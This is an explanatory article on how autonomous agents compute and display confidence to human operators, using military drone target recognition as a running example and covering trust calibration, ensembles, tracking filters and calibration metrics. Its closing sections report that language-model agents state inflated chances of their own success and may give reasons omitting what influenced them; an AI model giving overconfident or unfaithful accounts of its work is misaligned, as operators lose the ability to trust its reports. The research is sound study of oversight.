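# Displaying an autonomous agent's uncertainty and confidence to human operators

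## What it means for a machine to show its confidence

A confidence display is the part of an operator's screen, dashboard or headset that shows an automated system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. Designers have built them for cockpit warning systems, partly automated cars, air-defence consoles and software that plans routes for unmanned vehicles. Some show a percentage, while others use a word, a shaded icon or a warning light. They should all help the operator decide when to accept the system's output and when to check or overrule it.

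In an invented example, a small drone is watching a road. Its camera picks up a vehicle, and the software draws a box round it and labels it "hostile, 80%". A soldier with a tablet has to decide what to do. The parts of this example are ordinary. Target detectors produce a box, a class label and a confidence score for each object, as Lane, Holmes and Lamont Smith explain for radar images in *Target recognition in SAR images with low SWAP processing hardware*. The US Army calls this kind of software aided target recognition. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes the Army's effort to put it on small drones, and ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports trials with an operational unit and plans for a live flight test in Arizona. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on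 Command and Control* describes labels already added to a soldier's digital map to show how uncertain a target's identity is.

Taken at face value, the 80% means there is a four in five chance that "hostile" is the right label. It doesn't show what else the contact might be, and a friendly patrol calls for a very different degree of caution from a farmer's truck. The soldier also sees only the contacts that scored high enough to appear, because developers usually set a cut-off on the score. A higher cut-off removes more false detections but also some true ones. Whether 80% is enough to act on depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than holding back. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

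### One case and all cases

Confidence here means the agent's own estimate of the probability that a particular output is right or that a particular plan will succeed. Reliability is the share of cases in which the agent is right overall. The soldier may have learned in training that the software identifies most vehicles correctly. That describes the software's reliability under test conditions, and it stays the same whether the label shows 55% or 99% confidence.

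A system's overall accuracy can hide large differences between conditions. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, but fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later cited. An operator who relied on the 60% figure in a snowstorm would expect at least twice the actual accuracy. Confidence in each identification is worth displaying because it can change with the conditions. There are two ways to judge whether it does change, and by the right amount.

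Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its observed accuracy. If the agent is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 outputs marked 80% are correct. Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

An agent's confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers. Suppose the drone's classifier labels a hundred vehicles, gets eighty right, and prints "80%" on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but the soldier can't tell which twenty to look at again. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem in real data, with confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlapping heavily on some of its datasets. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates how weak discrimination can limit a language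 model that withholds its least confident answers. In its illustration, the model's confidence is well calibrated, but reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of its correct answers. Those figures concern chat systems, and a target classifier may do better or worse, but the difficulty is the same. Discrimination matters most when a soldier is choosing which of thirty contacts to check again, while calibration matters when the soldier is weighing the risk of acting on a particular one.

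### What the machine can be unsure about

Uncertainty is the wider term and covers anything the agent does not know. The drone's 80% expresses uncertainty about identity. *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) deals with the same problem, in a task where expert air-defence operators had a few minutes to identify an object from uncertain sensor data. An agent can also be uncertain about position. Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, discuss locating a submarine as well as identifying a radar contact; a crew can be certain that there is a submarine and have only a rough idea where it is. A third kind of uncertainty is about the outcome of a plan. If the drone's software proposes to lose sight of the vehicle behind a hill and pick it up on the far side, with a 70% chance of success, the figure depends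 on what the driver does next, and nobody can check it until the attempt is over.

Uncertainty in the data underlies all of these. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues trace a system's uncertainty to how it acquires data, transforms them and generates output. Engineers more often divide uncertainty into that which comes from the data (aleatoric) and that which comes from the model (epistemic). In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army's research laboratory, Marusich, Files and colleagues find that division too broad to help with a decision. They prefer categories such as corrupt, incomplete, inconsistent or imprecise information, each tied to its source. Knowing the source can help an operator decide what to do. Another pass with the camera may settle the question if the soldier's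 80% is low because the image is blurred, but not if it is low because the training images included no vehicle of this type.

An agent's confidence figure does not reflect every source of uncertainty. On the first day of the US-Iran war in 2026, a cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Pentagon had given no official explanation. If the sources are right, a confidence figure computed from those records could have been high for this mistaken strike, unless the calculation took the age of the records into account.

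A single percentage beside an icon makes these differences easy to forget. The soldier may take "80%" to cover the vehicle's position as well as its identity, though the classifier computed it only for the identity.

### Trust, reliance and capability

Most researchers take their terms for the operator's side from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review that brought together work on trust between people and work on trust in machines. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides the agent's output.

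Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as vulnerability itself, but Lee and See treat it as an attitude, separate from intention and action. Beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, which shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it is more trouble than doing the job by hand. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a rise in reliance is poor evidence of a rise in trust. Experimenters have not always kept the two separate. Some ask people how much they trust a system, while others infer trust from how often people rely on it. Marusich and colleagues cite evidence that the two measures respond differently as a system's behaviour changes.

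The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the agent's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so more reliance is not always better. *Engaging with AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" for following incorrect suggestions too much and "under-reliance" for following correct ones too little. Parasuraman and Riley's older terms are "misuse" and "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

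Counting how often people agree with an aid doesn't show which error they are making. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent experiments, reports that researchers still confuse reliance with appropriate reliance. One remedy is to have people decide both before and after seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results as follows.

| First decision | Machine's advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches to the advice |
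|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Correct reliance on the AI |

When the first decision and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine. Outside the laboratory, the soldier often makes no first decision, because the vehicle and its label appear at the same moment. Reliance is also scored in hindsight. If the drone's 80% is well calibrated and the soldier accepts every label shown with it, one acceptance in five will count as over-reliance, even where accepting was the best choice available. A display can't eliminate those errors, but it can help the operator focus checks where errors are most likely.

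Trust guides reliance well only if it matches the automation's capability, and Lee and See divide this match into three parts. The first, calibration, is how closely the level of trust corresponds to what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that capability and tends to lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and tends to lead to disuse. The word "calibration" also applies to the drone's percentages, but the soldier's trust can be well calibrated when the percentages are not, and vice versa. Here, "trust calibration" refers to the operator's trust, and "calibration" alone refers to the machine's confidence.

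Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A soldier who trusts the classifier about as much in fog as at noon has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity describes what the trust attaches to. Functional specificity means trusting the drone's vehicle detection without also trusting its estimates of allegiance. Temporal specificity means that trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment instead of reflecting its long-run average.

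An operator who knows a system's overall reliability can set a sensible average level of trust. Resolution and temporal specificity require information about the present case, which is the argument for showing confidence. That argument is stronger because people are slow to adjust their trust unaided. Marusich and colleagues list regularities found in experiments: trust at one moment strongly predicts trust at the next, failures change trust more than successes do, and adjustments shrink with experience when a system's reliability is constant. As a result, the operator's trust lags behind changes in the machine's performance. Most of those experiments used systems with fixed reliability, so they may not show how bad the lag becomes when conditions change quickly.

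### From estimate to decision

The 80% helps the soldier only if several steps work. The agent estimates a probability, and the display encodes it as a number, word or symbol. The operator reads the display, decides what to do, and learns from the result, which affects how they read the display next time. Lee and See draw a similar loop, running from the display through belief, trust and intention to reliance and back to the automation. A failure at any step can keep the display from helping the operator.

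The estimate failed badly in a 2021 US Air Force test. Developers had given an experimental target recogniser data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, that its accuracy was about 25% while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data. His figures were spoken and rough, but even if they are slightly off, an operator who read that display correctly and believed it would have been worse off than one who had no number.

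A display can lose detail from a good estimate when it turns the estimate into a symbol. If a map marks every contact rated above 70% with the same red diamond, a soldier cannot tell 71% from 99%. Designers have invented many ways to draw uncertainty, but a review by DST Group, Australia's defence science agency, found that much of the literature dealt with technical feasibility and paid little attention to how the techniques affected perception or thinking.

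Reading a confidence display takes attention that the operator may need elsewhere. When Kunze and colleagues showed drivers in a simulator a live display of the automation's uncertainty, the drivers took back control more safely, but their workload rose and the display interfered with their other tasks. People can also end up with a different level of confidence from the one the machine computed. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers, and found that people's confidence was generally less well calibrated. Matching the type of explanation to the model's confidence narrowed the gap but did not close it.

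An operator may read the confidence figure correctly and still act no differently. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes earlier findings as mixed. In one study it cites, signs of high uncertainty in a system's inputs lowered users' trust considerably, while in another, a confidence percentage had little effect on reliance when people had also seen the system's stated accuracy. *Engaging with AI* reports a more favourable result, that seeing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and not when it was wrong.

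Designers have the least control over the learning step. The soldier may never find out whether the vehicle was hostile, and without knowing that, cannot judge how reliable the machine's 80% is. Soldiers may rely on hearsay instead. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, and gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. Even when soldiers do learn the outcomes, a small sample can mislead them. If the 80% is perfectly calibrated and the cases are independent, a soldier who sees five such labels has about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one proved wrong. Since failures weigh more heavily than successes, that soldier may well start to discount an accurate number.

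## How an agent computes its confidence

Autonomous systems use several kinds of calculation to produce the confidence percentage on an operator's screen. The drone in the invented example needs one to label the vehicle, another to estimate where it is, and a third to judge whether a plan for following it will work. If a language model runs the mission, the model's confidence comes from a fourth kind of calculation.

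### From scores to percentages

The drone's classifier is a neural network. It takes in the pixels inside the box and produces a raw score for each label on its list. The scores have no fixed scale and can be negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label) = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose the scores are 3.0 for hostile, 1.0 for friendly and 0.8 for neutral. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 2.2, which total 25.0. Dividing each by the total gives 80% for hostile, 11% for friendly and 9% for neutral. The display usually shows only the largest percentage.

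Only the gaps between the scores affect the result. Scores of −7.0, −9.0 and −9.2 also give 80% for hostile, even if they are that low because the vehicle resembles nothing on the list. Softmax always divides 100% among the available labels. Adding an "unknown" label helps only partly, because the network learns what "unknown" looks like from the examples its developers chose.

### Disagreement between models

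Engineers try to capture some of the uncertainty that softmax misses by training several networks and comparing their outputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the best-known version, the deep ensemble, in which the networks share a design and training data but start from different random weights. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which applies the method to astronomical detections, averages the networks' probabilities to get a prediction and uses their standard deviation to measure disagreement. *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (2024) uses the largest gap between any two networks' probabilities for the same label.

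Two ensembles of five networks can both arrive at 80% for "hostile" and be in very different states:

| | All five output 80% | Four output 99%, one outputs 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 80% | 80% |
| Standard deviation | 0 points | 38 points |
| Largest gap | 0 points | 95 points |
| Entropy of the average | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Average entropy of the five | 0.72 bits | 0.11 bits |
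| Part due to disagreement | 0 bits | 0.61 bits |

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a choice between hostile and not hostile, it runs from 0 bits when one answer is certain to 1 bit when the two are equally likely. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard way of splitting entropy into two parts. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a term for disagreement between them. The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, and the disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model. In the right-hand column, nearly all the uncertainty is disagreement, which gives the soldier some reason to suspect an unfamiliar vehicle rather than a blurred picture.

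Bayesian methods get a similar measure by treating the network's weights as uncertain and averaging predictions over many plausible settings of them. The exact calculation is impractical for a large network, so engineers use approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through a single network several times, switches off random parts each time, and records how much the output varies.

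Disagreement is only indirect evidence that an input is unfamiliar. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that replace slow engineering simulations, notes that neither ensembles nor dropout explicitly compares a new input with the training data. If the networks have all learned much the same thing, they agree closely even when they are wrong. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) traces an ensemble's disagreement to the random starting weights. Varying those weights can't make up for a type of truck that was missing from the training images. The 2016 paper trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on images from classes it had never seen. Confidence was low and disagreement high for images that looked unlike the digits. This result is encouraging for odd-looking vehicles, but less so for a civilian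 truck that looks like a military one.

Storage and computation are also a problem on a small drone. A plain ensemble of five networks needs five times the storage of a single network and five passes for every image. *Tiny Deep Ensemble* reduces both by having the members share all their weights except those in the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network.

### What a tracking filter carries

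The drone would track the vehicle with a tracking filter, typically some form of Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the vehicle's position and velocity. The filter also keeps a covariance, a matrix of the expected squared errors in the estimate and how those errors vary together. Displays often draw the position part of the covariance as an ellipse.

In each cycle, the filter first moves the estimate forward using a model of how vehicles travel, and adds some variance because the vehicle may have turned or braked. It then combines this prediction with a new measurement, giving more weight to whichever of the two has the smaller variance. For example, if the predicted position and the sensor reading each have a standard deviation of 10 metres in one dimension, each variance is 100 square metres. The combined variance is 50 square metres, which lowers the standard deviation to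 about 7 metres. When the vehicle goes behind a hill, the filter has no new measurements to use, so the variance grows with every cycle.

Engineers supply the motion model, the variance to add at each step and the sensor's expected error. In the basic linear filter, the covariance depends on those settings and on when readings arrive, but not on their values. A reading 200 metres from the predicted position moves the estimate, yet it shrinks the covariance as much as a reading in the expected place. If that reading came from a different vehicle, the filter reports a small expected error around the wrong position.

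The covariance equals the real expected squared error only if the motion is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the settings are right. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) notes that in practice they often aren't. Designers therefore aim for a covariance at least as large as the actual mean squared error but as close to it as possible, a weaker goal that *Kalman Filter Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes. A filter whose covariance is too small is overconfident, which *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls "optimistic".

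Tuning is often manual. *Decoupled Quadratic Kalman Filter for Elliptical Extended Object Tracking* (2025) tested trackers that estimate a target's shape as well as its position, with the motion noise deliberately set too low. Four methods performed fairly well, but in the others, errors in shape and motion made each other worse. Combining sensors can also produce a covariance smaller than the actual error, and *Distributed Kalman Filter with Ultimately Accurate Fused Measurement Covariance* (2025) explains how this happens with one common method of fusing estimates across a network.

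### Counting successes in simulation

The planner needs a simulator and a definition of success to estimate the chance of finding the vehicle again beyond the hill. In each run, the software draws random values for variables such as the driver's speed and choice of turning, then simulates the plan to the end. If 720 of 1,000 runs succeed, the estimate is 72%.

The standard error of a 72% success rate over 1,000 simulated runs is √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. At 95% confidence the margin is about 3 points, so the range is roughly 69% to 75%. With 10,000 runs the margin would fall below 1 point. But the margin only describes how far the observed rate may be from the simulator's long-run success rate. If simulated drivers never stop behind a hill and real ones often do, more runs will narrow the margin without correcting the error.

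A low success rate can mean either a hard task or a bad plan for an easy one. Aitken, Israelsen, Ahmed and others developed factorized machine self-confidence partly to distinguish these cases. In *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) define self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its goals, given uncertainty about the world, its own state and its own reasoning. Experts assigned confidence ratings by hand in an earlier scheme by Hutchins and colleagues, but in the newer framework the agent generates them, as *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes.

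The framework has five factors: how well the agent has interpreted the user's intent, how well its model matches the world, how good its solver (the algorithm that searches for a plan) is, what outcomes to expect, and what past experience suggests. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) works out the solver and outcome factors in detail, using the example of a delivery robot that must cross a road network without being caught by a pursuer.

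For the outcome factor, software simulates the robot's plan 1,000 or 10,000 times and records the total reward from each run. An evaluator sets the lowest acceptable reward. In its simplest form, the score is (U − L) ÷ (U + L), where U is the average excess above that minimum and L is the average shortfall below it, both averaged over all runs. The score ranges from −1 to +1. If a plan has an even chance of beating the minimum by 25 or missing it by 5, U is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the score is 0.67. An operator who saw this displayed as "67%" could mistake it for the chance of success, which is only 50%. Plans with very different risks can also get the same score. For example, a plan that usually beats the minimum slightly but occasionally falls far short can score the same as one that usually falls slightly short but occasionally beats it by a lot.

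The solver factor compares the plan's simulated rewards with those from a "trusted solver", a slower algorithm with more computing power. The robot can't run that algorithm in the field, so neural networks trained on 341 random road networks predict how well it would do. The score runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the robot's solver and the trusted solver are equally good. In direct comparisons on a network of 13 junctions, solvers that looked six or more moves ahead roughly matched a trusted solver that looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 junctions, a solver that looked ten moves ahead fell far short of one that looked 25 ahead, so the same planner can deserve a high score on a small network and a low score on a larger one.

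The outcome score can be trusted only if the solver score is good, though the reverse doesn't hold. In one example from Israelsen and colleagues, a solver stopped early, and its plan scored below zero on every run even though the road network had plenty of escape routes. The outcome score of −1 was correct for that plan, but an operator who saw only that number could have wrongly blamed the road network.

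A working model factor would account for errors in the simulator by comparing its predictions with logs of what actually happened. Israelsen and colleagues discuss statistical tests for this but acknowledge that no such logs exist before the first mission on a new road network. Operators would most want the model factor's rating in unfamiliar places like these. The researchers show in simulation that the outcome and solver scores behave as designed, but this does not show how operators respond to them.

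### Language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a model trained on text to plan a task, call other software and act over many steps. Asking for the agent's confidence in the prompt is the method with the least overhead. From the conversation so far, the model generates text such as "72%" in the same way as the rest of its reply. The figure need not come from any count or simulation. The method works even with commercial models whose internals are closed, and Lin and colleagues estimate that it adds almost no overhead.

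Some researchers cite evidence that models can write plausible reasons for an answer that omit what actually influenced it. They caution that a stated percentage comes from a similar process. Stated percentages tend to be high and round. In the researchers' own question-answering test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated chance of success was too high on average at every step.

Developers can estimate an agent's confidence by running the same question several times, with some randomness, and comparing the answers. If eight of ten agree, the confidence is 80%. Software first groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. Semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are across these groups. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, and a result of eight out of ten still has a sampling error of roughly 25 percentage points either way. Sampling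 also measures consistency rather than correctness, so a model that makes the same mistake ten times scores 100%.

Developers who have access to the model's internal probabilities can also present it with a question and its proposed answer, then read off the probability it assigns to "True" as the next word.

Comparing actions is harder than comparing answers. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, and that identical requests can return different results if the situation changes between them. Repeated sampling also mixes uncertainty in the model with randomness in its environment.

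Researchers developed most of these methods for single answers, but an operator usually wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. Multiplying the confidence figures for the steps works if the steps succeed or fail independently and no failure can be repaired. Ten steps at 99% each would then give about 90%, and a hundred would give about 37%. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample in which two steps depend on the same coin toss. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so the product is 25%. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) finds that the usual signals miss uncertainty that compounds over a task, and tests diagnostic features drawn from the agent's process instead.

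### A percentage without its source

An operator who sees "72%" beside a plan can't tell whether it is a share of simulated runs, a rescaled outcome score or a number that a language model wrote. The useful response depends on which it is. Giving the solver more time may improve a poor plan, but it won't fix a bad simulator. For language-model agents, Lin and colleagues note that an ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, while a missing fact calls for a search, and a single score can't show which is needed.

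Combining confidence figures can hide further assumptions. Multiplying the drone's 80% for identity by 72% for the plan gives 58%, which is the chance that the vehicle is hostile and the plan works, provided the simulation assumed the vehicle was hostile. If the simulation already allowed for a wrong label, the multiplication counts the uncertainty about identity twice. The operator cannot tell from the 58% or the 72% on the screen which assumption the programmer made.

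Israelsen and colleagues describe an overall self-confidence score as still "largely notional". They suggest reporting the factors side by side or showing only the lowest. Showing only the lowest would at least prevent a good outcome score from hiding a weak solver, though the operator would still need to know which factor it was. Lin and colleagues discuss Papamarkou and colleagues' more ambitious proposal that every component of an agent pass on a full probability distribution instead of a single figure. None of the agent systems in the 120 papers they surveyed does this.

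## Whether the computed confidence can be believed

A single outcome can't show whether a confidence score was sound, since even with well-calibrated scores, outputs rated at 80% are wrong one time in five. To test the scores, a developer has to collect many outputs with known answers and compare the scores with how often the outputs were correct.

### Measuring calibration

The developer sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and calculates the average confidence and the share of correct outputs in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average confidence. (Statisticians use "reliability" here to mean calibration, not overall accuracy.) Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

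Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all outputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose the drone's detector makes 200 detections. It assigns 90% confidence to half of them, and 75 of those 100 are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 100, and 60 of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, and each bin holds half the detections, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. A soldier who acts only on the 90% detections faces a gap of 0.15, twice the ECE.

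A detector that always says 70% and is right 70% of the time gets a perfect ECE of zero, just as the classifier that printed "80%" on every vehicle would. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, warn about this loophole and also report the Brier score, which does not reward it in the same way. In its simplest form, for outputs that are either right or wrong, the formula is:

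Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong

A lower Brier score is better, but the score combines calibration and discrimination, so a bad one doesn't show which is poor. A third measure, AUROC, covers only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't separate right outputs from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

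The table compares the two detectors above with a third that is also right 70% of the time. Out of 100 detections, the third detector assigns 90% confidence to 60, of which 54 are right, and 40% confidence to the other 40, of which 16 are right.

| | 90% and 60%, overconfident at 90% | Always 70% | 90% and 40%, both accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
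| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The detector that always shows 70% confidence has a better ECE and Brier score than the overconfident one, but only the overconfident one helps the soldier choose what to check. A developer who reports a single measure can therefore make a poor display look good.

ECE also compares averages within each bin, so overconfident and underconfident outputs in the same bin cancel out, and the result changes with the choice of bins. Nor does it show whether the scores are too high or too low. This matters to the soldier because an overconfident "hostile" label can lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle, while an underconfident one mostly causes delay. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proposes a measure that flags overconfidence separately. In 8,000 simulated experiments, the measure rarely flagged well-calibrated or underconfident scores.

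### Temperature scaling

Concern about neural networks' confidence largely began with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared a small five-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on photographs from 100 categories. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues suggested that this happens because, once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training error further only by raising its confidence.

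Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one number, T, before the softmax step turns the scores into probabilities. If the raw scores are 2 for "hostile" and 0 for "not hostile", then at T = 1 "hostile" gets e² ÷ (e² + 1), or 88%. At T = 2 the scores become 1 and 0, and "hostile" gets 73%. "Hostile" still leads, so the label and the detector's accuracy stay the same. The developer chooses the T that makes the correct labels most probable overall on a set of labelled images kept out of training. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, and it generally did better than more elaborate methods on image tasks.

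When there are only two labels, temperature scaling can't make a score more discriminating, because it doesn't change how cases are ranked. It also needs some misclassified examples to set the temperature, T, properly. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, tried it on MSTAR, a public benchmark of radar images of military vehicles. Their first network was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.011, and it classified every held-out image correctly. Because there were no errors, the fitting procedure lowered T to 0.03, which pushes almost any score towards 100%. The ECE on the test images roughly doubled, to 0.021.

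The average for that first network also conceals a large gap between confidence and accuracy. Before any adjustment, the gap was 0.66 in the worst bin. That bin may have held very few images, since the network was right 98% of the time, but those are the doubtful cases for which an operator would consult the score.

### When conditions change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to choose T come from the same conditions as the images the system will meet later. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions differ. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. On one standard image set, a quarter of the distorted versions gave an ECE of at least 0.29 for a plain network, 0.18 for a network with temperature scaling and 0.11 for an ensemble of ten networks. Temperature scaling still helped there, but the ensemble's advantage over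 it increased with the distortion. On data about clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse than leaving the scores alone. Calibration worsened for every method as conditions moved away from those of training.

These are old networks, but later work finds the same pattern. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network calibrated on two collections of digit images had an ECE of 0.015 on images like those and 0.162 on a third collection. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors in new settings, reports that calibration often fails, that detectors can be overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with an object's class, size and position in the image. A single temperature can't correct a detector that is overconfident about trucks and underconfident about people.

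In radar target recognition, a second network that Lee and Kim trained on the MSTAR images had near-perfect accuracy in training and on the held-out set. On the test images, its accuracy was only 76% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.183. A developer relying on the held-out set would have had no warning of this.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) suggests one reason why good test results carry over poorly to new conditions. A network that scored 99% on MSTAR still scored 73% when it was trained and tested on images with the vehicle blacked out, where guessing would give 10%. These images showed only a narrow frame of ground around the edge, which was enough to identify most of the vehicles. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set covering 40 types of civilian vehicle, the figures were 91% and 63%.

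Shaya then trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 97% to 23%, and it rose to 31% when the network saw only the vehicle, so the background was causing some of the errors. The networks would stay calibrated only if their average confidence also fell by about 74 points. Shaya did not record confidence, but the US Air Force's 2021 test, where confidence was 90% and accuracy was about 25%, suggests that confidence may hardly fall at all.

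Viewing angle had a similar effect. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training images were 15 degrees away in depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down), 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same amount of training data over more angles did not help. The work is a single-author preprint that mainly tests two network designs, but the effects are large and held across repeated runs.

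### Detectors and their missed targets

A detector has to find objects as well as name them, which makes its confidence harder to judge. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that most calibration research covers classifiers and that a missed object has no confidence score at all. Even well-calibrated labels on a soldier's map give no information about the vehicles that the detector failed to find.

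Recalibrated confidence scores can be accurate for the detections on an operator's screen even as the detector misses more objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment on foggy street scenes in which Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression, a method that replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level without reversing the levels' order. Calibration improved, but the detector still located objects less accurately in the fog. In another experiment the paper discusses, most of a detector's errors on unfamiliar driving footage were missed objects. Both groups of researchers had tuned the cut-off for displaying a detection on data like the training data, so neither could guarantee a particular miss rate in the new conditions.

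Researchers must also decide what counts as a correct detection. The usual rule divides the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts the detection if the result exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. A box 100 pixels wide that sits 4 pixels too far to one side scores 0.92. A box 10 pixels wide with the same offset scores 0.43 and counts as wrong, though a soldier would still see it on the target. People in infrared images from drones are about that small. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) found that training a detector to match its confidence to the overlap rule left it underconfident about such targets. In every subgroup of one drone dataset, the calibration error was higher than for the detector without this training. Using a smoother measure of how close the boxes are reduced the error.

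Two methods that correct confidence during training, both designed for flat images, also performed poorly when *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applied them to detectors that place objects in three dimensions. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) cites Kuzucu and colleagues' finding that well-designed corrections applied after training can do better. Developers can make these corrections without retraining the detector, but they still need labelled images from the place where it will work.

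Often there are no labels from the new setting. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that existing methods for recalibrating without them overestimate accuracy there because they rely on data from the old setting. Another approach is to use the average confidence on new data as an estimate of accuracy. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that radar detectors tend to become overconfident when the echoes differ from those in training, so this estimate is too high when it is most needed. Counting the share of outputs below a fixed confidence is less sensitive to the exact confidence values, but it still assumes that low confidence goes with error in the new conditions.

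### Agents that predict their own success

Language-model agents have some of the worst measured scores. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks each. A second agent, built on the same model, read each finished piece of work and stated the probability that it was correct. Automated tests determined whether the work was actually correct.

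| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

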